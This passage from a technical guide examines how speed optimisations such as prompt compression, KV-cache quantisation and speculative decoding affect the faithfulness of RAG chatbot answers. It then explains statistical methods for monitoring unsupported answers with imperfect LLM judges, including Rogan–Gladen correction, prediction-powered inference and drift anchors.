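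Compression often improved accuracy on long contexts. With LongLLMLingua, which uses the question to decide what to keep, the score on questions about a single document rose from 0.149 to 0.301. An operator who looked only at accuracy would choose compression without noticing that a larger share of the statements were hallucinated. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the added hallucinations to lost information, because models tend to fill the gaps left by incomplete sentences.

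The compressed text itself can also be wrong. *EffComp* (2026) compares three compressors by asking LLMs whether the shortened text follows from the original. The average hallucination rate was 25% for EffComp, which extracts text, and 34% and 53% for two methods that write new text. Extraction can still change the meaning, for example by deleting "unless" from a rule.

An operator who compresses retrieved passages should check the chatbot's answers against the originals. Suppose a compressor shortens P1 to "Employees carry over five unused days", and the chatbot tells someone with two unused days that they will have five next year. A judge given only the compressed passage may accept this answer. Comparing it with the original P1 would catch the mistake, whether the compressor or the chatbot made it.

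Compressing retrieved documents doesn't always save time. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026), the full documents took about nine seconds to read. Extracting snippets reduced this by over 75%, but having a model write a new snippet for each question took up to 59 seconds. That comparison measured accuracy rather than faithfulness.

### Smaller models, less reasoning and reused answers

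A smaller model processes passages and generates text faster. In the *RAGMark* tests, Llama 3.2 1B took 70 milliseconds to produce its first token with ten passages, compared with 322 for the 8B model. Switching to a smaller model could improve or weaken grounding, because smaller models make more mistakes when they combine passages but also have less memorized information to use in place of them. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered from memory much less often than the largest.

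Reducing the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can also go either way. Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* compares hallucination rates on the company's own summarisation leaderboard in early 2025:

| Developer | Models compared | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 3.0% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% |
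| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The reasoning models did worse in every pair. But they were also trained differently, so an operator can't infer from the comparison what happens when a given model reasons less.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares the same model with and without reasoning, though only on correctness. Turning reasoning on corrected 12.3% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to trivia questions and made 5.4% wrong that had been right. Turning it off would reverse both changes, so accuracy would fall by only about seven points even though about 18% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. Faithfulness could likewise change in many more answers than the difference in the average score suggests.

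Reusing a stored answer is faster than any of these because it skips the model, but it can give a wrong answer when the system treats two different questions as the same. "What happens to my unused leave?" and "What happens to my unused leave if I'm on parental leave?" have very similar embeddings, but their answers differ if the policy makes an exception for parental leave. A stored answer can also become outdated. If the company raises the limit in P1, the old answer still passes a check against the passages stored with it, so the check needs to use the current passages.

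### Stored KV caches

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When the model later generates text, it uses the keys to weight the earlier tokens and combines their values accordingly. The KV cache holds the keys and values for every token processed so far. An operator can compute and store a document's cache once, then load it for later questions so the model doesn't have to process the document again.

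These caches are large. For Qwen2.5-7B, each token needs two lists of 128 numbers for each of 4 attention heads in each of 28 layers:

$$2 \times 128 \times 4 \times 28 = 28{,}672 \text{ numbers}$$

At 16 bits per number, each token takes up about 57 kilobytes. An index with 700,000 chunks, like GOV.UK Chat's, would need about 20 terabytes if each chunk had 500 tokens.

Quantisation saves space by rounding the numbers. Four bits allow 16 levels, so if a group of numbers ranges from −1 to 2, the levels are 0.2 apart and 0.33 becomes 0.4. Eight bits allow 256 levels, about 0.012 apart, so the rounding error is at most 0.006. The software also has to store the range of each group. If that takes 32 bits for every 64 numbers, a 4-bit cache uses 4.5 bits per number and is about 3.6 times smaller than a 16-bit one.

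Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, tested whether this rounding affects faithfulness. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 300 questions from RGB, which comes with both relevant and distracting passages, and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two passages. The model answered each question with one, three and five retrieved chunks. For each number of chunks, it answered once after reading the text normally and once from a stored cache at each of 16, 8 and 4 bits, giving 3,600 answers per dataset.

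The question, passages and instructions stayed the same, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so differences between the stored caches came from the rounding. On 50 examples, the 16-bit cache reproduced the results of normal reading.

An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the main judge of faithfulness, with the verifier HHEM and an entailment model as further checks.

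The 8-bit caches were about half the size of the 16-bit ones and had almost no effect on correctness or faithfulness. The 4-bit caches did considerable damage. The table compares them with the 16-bit caches, with the three depths combined.

| Change from 16 to 4 bits | RGB | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to wrong | 133 | 117 |
| Wrong to correct | 10 | 24 |
| Correctness unchanged, lost faithfulness | 231 | 173 |
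| Correctness unchanged, gained faithfulness | 24 | 31 |

### A test that counts only changed labels

Asad and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, to check whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question from the same passages, one from each cache. The test uses only pairs in which the two answers have different labels, because pairs with matching labels don't favour either cache.

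If the change to 4 bits made no difference overall, each changed label would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Let *b* be the number of losses and *c* the smaller number of gains. With *n* = *b* + *c*, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Suppose an operator tests a faster chatbot on 100 questions, and ten labels change, with eight losses and two gains. Then

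$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 10 + 45}{1024} \approx 0.11$$

A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence of harm. With 80 losses and 20 gains, the chance would be about one in a billion.

The test doesn't measure how large the harm is. Eighty losses and 20 gains give the same *p* among 200 questions as among 100,000, but they are much more alarming among 200. An operator therefore also needs the net loss as a share of all pairs.

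For faithfulness on RGB, the audit reports *p* below 10⁻³⁸. For HotpotQA it reports *p* below 10⁻³⁰, but the published counts give roughly 10⁻²⁴. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because the same questions appear at all three depths, so the changes are not independent. The conclusion still holds, because even a third as many changes on RGB (77 losses against 8 gains) would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

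### Whether accuracy tests would have missed the damage

Asad and colleagues say that accuracy metrics don't detect this loss of faithfulness, but accuracy also fell, by a net 123 of 900 answers (about 14 percentage points) on RGB and 93 of 900 (about 10 points) on HotpotQA. An operator who compared accuracy with and without the 4-bit cache would have had good reason to reject it.

Accuracy understated the damage. Of the roughly 757 RGB pairs in which correctness didn't change, a net 207, or about 27%, lost faithfulness. On HotpotQA, the figure was about 19%. A milder form of quantisation might reduce faithfulness while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, but the 8-bit results don't show this because both stayed about the same.

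According to the abstract, more than 90% of faithfulness changes were negative "even among answers that remain factually correct", but the share was 91% on RGB and 85% on HotpotQA. The "correctness unchanged" category also includes answers that were wrong both times. The published counts don't separate these from answers that stayed correct, so it is unclear how often a correct answer lost its support.

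The HotpotQA result is also less certain because the judge agreed with human labels only 76% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 92% on RGB. Random mistakes should create about as many false gains as false losses, so they wouldn't explain the imbalance, but a systematic difference between the two sets of answers might.

One such difference is that the model refused less often. Given a single chunk, it refused to answer 51% of HotpotQA questions with the 16-bit cache and 32% with the 4-bit one. Many of those refusals were probably right, since the questions need at least two passages. Some of the guesses that replaced them happened to contain the correct answer, which raised accuracy. The model refused about 59 fewer of the 300 questions, which may explain a substantial part of the 173 losses. Guessing instead of refusing is a serious failure for a policy chatbot, but it is a different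 problem from a correct answer losing its support.

The damage seemed to grow with more retrieved text. As measured by HHEM, the 4-bit cache's hallucination rate on RGB was 9 points higher than the 16-bit cache's with one chunk and 26 points higher with five. On HotpotQA, the gap grew from 5 to 25 points. The trend wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), but the test fitted a line to only three numbers of chunks, so it could easily have missed a real trend. On RGB, the gap also grew with the share of distracting passages, and this result was significant with three and five chunks.

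Asad and colleagues tested only one small model and one way of rounding at 4 bits. They also computed each cache from all the retrieved chunks together. This isolates the effect of rounding, but the cache can be reused only for questions that retrieve the same chunks in the same order. A system that stores a separate cache for each document has to combine the caches, which can cause additional errors.

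The audit doesn't test quantising the model itself. Operators who want smaller caches could reasonably start with 8 bits, which shrinks the cache by about half the maximum factor with little sign of harm, and test faithfulness on their own documents before going further.

### Compressing the model's own reasoning

In a related study, *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They compressed the KV cache of that reasoning and measured whether the explanation the model then gave was a valid argument for its answer. This is a different kind of faithfulness from the one measured in RAG systems, because they did not check the answers against retrieved documents.

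An uncompressed model wrote its reasoning for each problem. The researchers then compressed the cache of this same text in different ways and had the model continue. An LLM judge decided whether the final answer was correct and whether the argument for it was fully correct. The judge agreed with a human auditor on 94.6% of 400 outputs.

The table shows some results for Qwen3-8B on AIME, a mathematics competition. SnapKV keeps the tokens that seem to matter most and deletes the rest. In this test it kept 256 tokens, about 2% of a typical piece of reasoning. KIVI keeps every token but stores each number in two bits.

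| Cache | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 67.4% | 4.3% |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 67.4% | 4.5% |
| SnapKV, 256 tokens | 50.0% | 65.5% |

With SnapKV, the model could often still recover the answer from the remaining tokens, but not the argument for it. Accuracy reflected even less of the damage on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. With LagKV, which also deletes tokens, the model's accuracy was 57.9%, slightly higher than the 57.7% without compression. But the reasoning was flawed in 90.2% of its correct answers, compared with 42.3% without compression.

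Two bits did much less harm on AIME than four bits did in the RAG audit, and one likely reason is that the rounding methods differed. A few positions in the keys tend to have very large numbers, and KIVI groups each position across many tokens so that the large numbers don't distort the others. The audit instead grouped different positions within the same token. The tasks also differ in that a model's finished reasoning often repeats its conclusion several times, while a retrieved passage may state a date only once.

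KIVI did reduce accuracy on RULER, a test with questions about texts of 32,000 tokens. Accuracy was 64.3% with KIVI and 78.9% without compression, so here the damage did show up in the accuracy score. This test is closer to RAG because answers depend on finding specific facts.

### Copying from passages to save time

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by giving it several words to check at once. A small model usually proposes the words, and the large model accepts those that fit its own probabilities. The standard version doesn't change the distribution of the large model's answers, so it shouldn't affect grounding.

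Speculative RAG takes the proposed words from the retrieved documents instead, but copied words aren't necessarily evidence for the answer. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NEST, a method that accepts copied text under looser conditions. According to the source, 117 aircraft had flown without meeting safety rules. NEST wrote a "1", copied another "1" from the source, and answered that there were 11.

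Signé and colleagues use copying for accuracy rather than speed. In their method, CHyD, an opening square bracket starts a quotation. Until the bracket closes, the software sets the probability of every token to zero unless it continues an exact passage from the documents or closes the bracket. If the model has written "[expire on 31" from P2, it can continue with "March" or close the bracket, but not write "May".

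Across three models and four datasets, 98% to 100% of CHyD's quotations were exact. When the same models wrote quotations freely, the share was as low as 37% on one medical dataset. The few failures seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which didn't trigger the restriction.

The guarantee covers only the words inside the brackets. Both "A half-time employee can carry over [five] days" and "You can carry over [five unused days] and the company will pay you for the rest" contain exact quotations from P1. The model still determines what is quoted and what is written around it. An operator who uses CHyD would still need to check the claims, though a reader can trust that the quotations are exact.

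CHyD is also slower on long passages. On the medical dataset, it took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer, versus 1.6 to 2.5 for free quotation. Signé and colleagues accept this delay because they are interested in uses like aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow a manual's exact wording.

### Speed changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic published a post-mortem on its programming tool, Claude Code, after weeks of complaints about quality. Two of the three causes of the quality problems were changes Anthropic had made to reduce waiting. The post-mortem doesn't concern RAG or measure faithfulness.

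On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users had long delays. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon said the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

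The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". A test that used only new sessions would not have triggered the bug.

The third cause was a change to the tool's instructions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. The underlying model had not changed, and all three problems were fixed by 20 April.

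A RAG chatbot could have a similar fault if an operator shortened the conversation history to save time. Suppose an employee says they work half-time and, several turns later, asks about the carry-over limit. If the software has deleted the earlier message, the chatbot may give an answer that the passages support but that doesn't apply to that employee. The answer would get a high faithfulness score, and a test set of single questions would never include the case.

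## Detecting a change in a running chatbot

An operator who has shortened the retrieved passages to save time wants to know whether unsupported answers have become more common. A judge can help estimate the change in their rate even if many of its verdicts on single answers are wrong. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the operator can measure them and correct for them.

### Blocking, sampling and replaying

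Operators can run a faithfulness check at three points, which need different things from it.

| | Blocking | Sampling | Replaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before the user sees an answer | Hours or days after the answer | Before a release |
| Questions | All live questions | A random sample of live questions | A fixed set |
| Speed needed | A second or less | Little | Little |
| Accuracy needed | Few mistakes on single answers | Error rates that are known and stable | Error rates that are the same for both versions |

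Many checks are too slow to block an answer before the user sees it. In Yu, Xing and Han's tests of LatentAudit, the GPT-4o judge was too slow for this, and SelfCheckGPT, which generates ten more answers and checks for inconsistencies, was even slower, at about 28.5 seconds. Either could still score a sample of answers overnight.

### A rise from 5% to 8%

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers contain an unsupported claim, and a new release raises this to 8%. An LLM judge flags 80% of the bad answers (its catch rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 answers:

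| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 500 | 800 |
| Bad answers flagged | 400 | 640 |
| Good answers flagged | 475 | 460 |
| All flags | 875 (8.75%) | 1,100 (11%) |

Bad answers have become 60% more common, but flags only 26% more common. Before the release, 400 of the 875 flags (46%) are correct, so an operator who used this judge to block answers would withhold 475 good answers and 400 bad ones, and would still let 100 bad answers through.

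For monitoring, the same judge is good enough. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of bad answers, $f$ the flagged rate, $t$ the catch rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The flags come from bad answers that the judge catches and good answers that it wrongly flags, so

$$f = t\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta) = a + (t-a)\,\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{f-a}{t-a}$$

This recovers both true rates:

$$\frac{0.0875-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.05, \qquad \frac{0.11-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.08$$

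Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and medical researchers use it to correct the results of imperfect screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to LLM judges, provided that the catch rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. A judge that doesn't meet this condition is no better than guessing.

### How many answers to check

A difference of 2.25 points between two flagged rates can easily arise by chance in a small sample. The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each period is

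$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[f_1(1-f_1)+f_2(1-f_2)\big]}{(f_2-f_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.178}{0.0225^2} \approx 2{,}750$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). A perfect judge would need only about 1,060 answers per period. With the imperfect judge, detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 6%, takes about 23,000 answers per period.

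Replaying the same questions through both versions usually takes fewer questions than using separate sets, because some questions are hard for both versions and are flagged both times. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends comparing versions on the same items for this reason. Only the questions whose labels change affect the result, as in the paired test used for the KV-cache audit. Suppose 4.1% of the questions go from passed to flagged and 1.9% go the other way. The flagged rate still rises by about 2.25 points, but about 930 questions are enough for the same power. If the flags in the two runs were unrelated, about 18% of the labels would change, and replaying would have no advantage.

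A fixed set contains only the questions somebody thought to include, so an operator also needs a sample of live traffic, even if that sample takes longer to show a change.

### Measuring the judge's mistakes

To estimate the two error rates, people label a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed, because any unfaithful answers it missed are among them.

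Suppose they label 400 answers and find 20 bad ones, of which the judge flagged 16. It also flagged 19 of the 380 good ones. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but it could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The estimated false-alarm rate is 5%, but it could plausibly be from 3.2% to 7.7%. The corrected rate of bad answers before the release is 7.2% if the false-alarm rate is 3.2%, and about 1.5% if it is 7.7%.

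Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry this uncertainty through to the result. With $n$ judged answers, and $m_b$ bad and $m_g$ good answers in the labelled sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(t-a)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_g} + \theta^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_b}\right]$$

For 2,750 judged answers and the 400 labels above, this gives 5% ± 3.3 points. About 70% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, so judging more answers would hardly help. Ignoring the judge and counting the 20 bad answers among the 400 gives a smaller margin of error, at 5% ± 2.1 points.

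Lee and colleagues found that this can happen with real judges too. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested would have improved on human labels alone. The correction is most likely to help when the true rate is near one half, but most operators hope that their chatbot's rate of bad answers is much lower.

The judge is more useful for measuring the *change*. If the error rates are the same in both periods, the false-alarm rate cancels out of the numerator:

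$$\theta_2-\theta_1 = \frac{f_2-f_1}{t-a} = \frac{0.0225}{0.75} = 0.03$$

With the same 400 labels, the estimated rise is now 3 ± 2.2 points, which is clear evidence of harm. Getting the same power from human labels alone would require labeling about 1,060 answers in each period.

These intervals assume that answers are independent, but several answers may come from one conversation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling. It uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers are similar. Each of 10,000 rounds draws whole papers at random, draws new values for the judge's error rates from their plausible range, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. An operator could resample whole conversations in the same way.

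The labels and flags must also refer to the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction chatbots, warns that its own illustrative correction mixes a catch rate for error patterns with a flagged rate for single turns. It is just as easy to mix rates for claims and answers, which differ because a judge that fails an answer for one bad claim wrongly flags a larger share of answers than of claims.

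That study also had a batch in which the judge flagged nothing. No correction is possible in this case, because the answers may contain no errors or the judge may be unable to detect the ones they contain. Only human labels can show which is true.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both versions. Suppose the new release writes longer answers but is just as faithful as the old one. If the extra length raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 7.4%, the flagged rate rises to 11%, as in the original example. An operator who applies the old error rates will wrongly report that bad answers have risen to 8%.

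Correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for both models can make a comparison less accurate than using the raw scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' accuracy on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its Youden's *J*, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The raw judge scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points.

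This is an extreme case, because a judge with a *J* of 0.09 is barely better than guessing. But Fiedler also found an error on mathematics questions, where the judge was better and its *J* did not differ clearly between the models. The models were almost equal on these questions, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. When models are this close, a small difference in the judge's error rates can reverse their order.

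A judge that agrees closely with people can still make more mistakes on one version of the chatbot than on the other, and a single agreement figure won't show this. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores at all, and describes a real judge with "substantial agreement" that produced a highly significant but false result.

The safest remedy is to have reviewers label some answers from each version without knowing which version produced them. Reviewers miss errors too, so the "true" rate is the rate that these reviewers would find, but the comparison can still be valid if they are equally strict with both versions.

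### Prediction-powered inference

If people label answers from every version, prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels more efficiently. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and ARES, a system for evaluating RAG chatbots, was an early application. The method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unlucky sample:

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(f - f_L)$$

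Here $h$ is the share of labelled answers that people found bad, $f_L$ is the share of labelled answers that the judge flagged, and $f$ is the share of unlabelled answers that the judge flagged. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the basic version.

Suppose people label 400 answers from the new release and find 7% bad. The judge flags 10% of those 400 but 11% of the rest. The labelled sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so the estimated share of bad answers rises to 7% + (11% − 10%) = 8%.

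This works even if the judge is biased, because the bias affects $f$ and $f_L$ equally. But the labels have to be recent. Using the labels from before the release would give 5% + (11% − 8.75%) = 7.25%, which is too low. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased when the true rate differs between the labelled and unlabelled answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, but not if the judge's error rates change. PPI is therefore the better choice for an operator with fresh labels. An operator with only old labels has to use Rogan–Gladen and hope that the judge's error rates are the same for the new version.

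A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight. In the example, the interval based on 400 labels before the release would narrow only from ±2.1 to about ±1.8 points. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the method is worthwhile if the squared correlation between judge and human labels is at least 0.4. The judge in the invented example reaches 0.33, even though its catch rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 5% sound respectable.

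Arawjo's software accepts as few as 15 labels. That is far too few here, because a random sample of 15 answers would contain no bad ones 46% of the time.

Most PPI methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A team that labels extra answers whenever the score looks bad breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer methods that don't require it.

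### Looking every week

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable for one release, but an operator who runs it every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and nothing changes. Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests keeps the yearly chance to 5% or less, but the test in the example would then need about 6,000 answers per period instead of 2,750.

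Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes one that also ignores harmless changes. New kinds of questions don't trigger it unless the error rate rises by more than a chosen margin.

That method used only human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds labels from a model. In one test, a small question-answering model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Each step had one human-labelled answer and 15 without human labels. The extra labels brought the alarm forward only slightly, from about step 530 to about step 500. By then, the model had answered about 3,500 more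 questions since its error rate passed the limit.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over everything since launch. If a chatbot runs for a year at 5% and then for four weeks at 8%, its average is only 5.2%. An operator could restart the average at each release.

### When the judge itself is updated

The company that provides the judge may also change it. If an update raises the judge's catch rate to 90% and its false-alarm rate to 7%, the flagged rate for an unchanged chatbot rises from 8.75% to about 11%, which again looks like the harmful release.

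If the operator knows the judge was updated, correcting for it takes fairly little work. The new judge can score the answers people have already labelled, which gives its error rates without further labelling. It should also rescore the stored answers from the earlier period, so that the flagged rates for both periods come from the same judge.

The judge may be updated without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, into the answers the judge scores. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

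Li tested this on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. With 200 anchors and one of them rescored after every five live answers, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When a simulated change made the judge harsher, the smaller set of anchors revealed it too slowly, and the monitor attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. Li proposes using more anchors and waiting after an alarm, in case the anchors reveal a change in the judge. A common method that repeats an ordinary test after every new score raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

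Anchors suit faithfulness particularly well because each one can be stored with its retrieved passages. Its label then stays valid even after the company changes its leave policy.

### Finding the cause

Once the judge is ruled out, the next suspect is the mix of questions. Suppose 14% of answers about parental leave are bad, and 4% of all others. If parental leave makes up 10% of the questions, the overall rate is 5%. Then the company announces a new parental leave policy, and the share rises to 40%:

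$$0.4 \times 14\% + 0.6 \times 4\% = 8\%$$

The overall rate of bad answers has risen from 5% to 8%, although the chatbot is as reliable on each topic as before. The rise still deserves attention because users are getting more bad answers, but undoing the latest release won't help.

Separate rates for each topic reveal this, as well as the opposite problem, a fault in one topic that doesn't show in the overall average. In Li's tests, a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors sometimes did.

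If the mix of questions isn't the cause of the change, the operator can replay old questions and restore one part of the old system at a time. This requires a record of each question with its retrieved passages, the prompt, the model version and the settings. The invented results below are corrected for the judge's mistakes.

| Questions | Passages | Prompt | Model | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
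| This week's | New | New | New | 8.0% |
| Last month's | New | New | New | 7.9% |
| Last month's | Old | New | New | 7.6% |
| Last month's | Old | Old | New | 5.2% |
| Last month's | Old | Old | Old | 5.0% |

The chatbot does almost as badly on last month's questions as on this week's, so the questions are not the cause. Restoring the old passages makes little difference, but restoring the old prompt removes most of the rise in answers scored as unfaithful.

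If the old passages had lowered the rate instead, the operator would still have to find out why. The search may have become worse, or someone may have edited the documents. An edit could, for example, leave both the old five-day limit and a new eight-day one in the index, so that the chatbot can't state either without contradicting a passage. Running the old search on the new documents would distinguish these causes.

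The order of the steps can matter, because changes sometimes interact. For example, an old model might refuse to answer when a passage is missing, while a new one guesses. Retrieving fewer passages would then do harm only with the new model. To check for such interactions, the operator can also start from the old system and introduce the new parts one by one.

Small differences in such a table may be noise. Many chatbots choose words partly at random, so running the unchanged system twice shows how many labels change by chance. If another company runs the old model, it may not be available after the switch, which is a good reason to complete the comparison beforehand.

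### Cascades

A cascade runs a lightweight check on every answer and sends only the doubtful ones to a stronger judge. Suppose the lightweight check sends on 30% of answers, including 95% of the bad ones, and the judge catches 80% of the bad answers it receives. The cascade then catches 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of bad answers, with 30% of the judge calls needed to judge every answer.

Real first-pass checks may not be this good. Bouke's removal test, for example, has a best AUC of 0.745. If its scores for supported and unsupported sentences follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of the unsupported sentences means also sending on about three-quarters of the supported ones, which removes most of the saving.

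The judge also can't correct mistakes in answers it never receives. The removal test tends to pass claims like (c), so a rise in unsupported inferences could go unnoticed. An operator who uses a cascade for monitoring should also send the judge a random sample of the answers that passed the removal test.

### Fallback answers

If a check rejects an answer before the user sees it, the chatbot needs a fallback response. In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) tested several fallbacks on short factual questions. Their systems produced an answer and predicted whether the retrieved passages supported it.

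Checking the finished answer with an entailment model or an LLM generally worked better than asking beforehand whether the passages contained an answer. For large models, however, telling the model to reply "DONT KNOW" when the passages lacked the answer worked nearly as well. Qwen 2.5 72B averaged an F1 of 71.8 with this instruction and 72.5 with the best combination of methods. But the instruction has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who will accept more refusals to get fewer wrong answers needs a separate check.

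One fallback was to answer from the model's memory. On biomedical questions, half of which the passages could not answer, this improved accuracy by about 10% for Llama 3 70B and hardly at all for the smallest models. On the two general-knowledge datasets, where the passages answered about 82% of the questions, most models gained little or nothing. For a leave policy, this fallback would be a mistake because it replaces one unsupported answer with another.

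Another fallback was to pass rejected answers to a larger model. Filice and colleagues found that better checks gave higher accuracy for the same number of calls to the larger model. This fallback suits a policy chatbot if the passages contain the answer and the small model misread them, but the larger model should also refuse if the answer isn't there.

The last option is to give no answer. Filice and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions and measured its accuracy on the questions it answered as the share it answered varied. Accuracy averaged 67.3 when the system relied only on the model's own confidence, and 74.3 when it also used the check on the finished answer.

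Each of these questions had one short correct answer, so the system could accept or reject a response as a whole. A longer answer may need a partial fallback. For the four-part leave answer, the chatbot could keep (a) and (b), drop (c) and (d), and say that the policy it found doesn't cover part-time limits or payment.

Blocking and fallbacks also affect monitoring because they hide failed drafts from users. If the operator scores only what users see, the model can become much less faithful while the score barely moves and users receive more refusals. The operator can detect this change by also scoring the drafts and recording how often the fallback replaces them.
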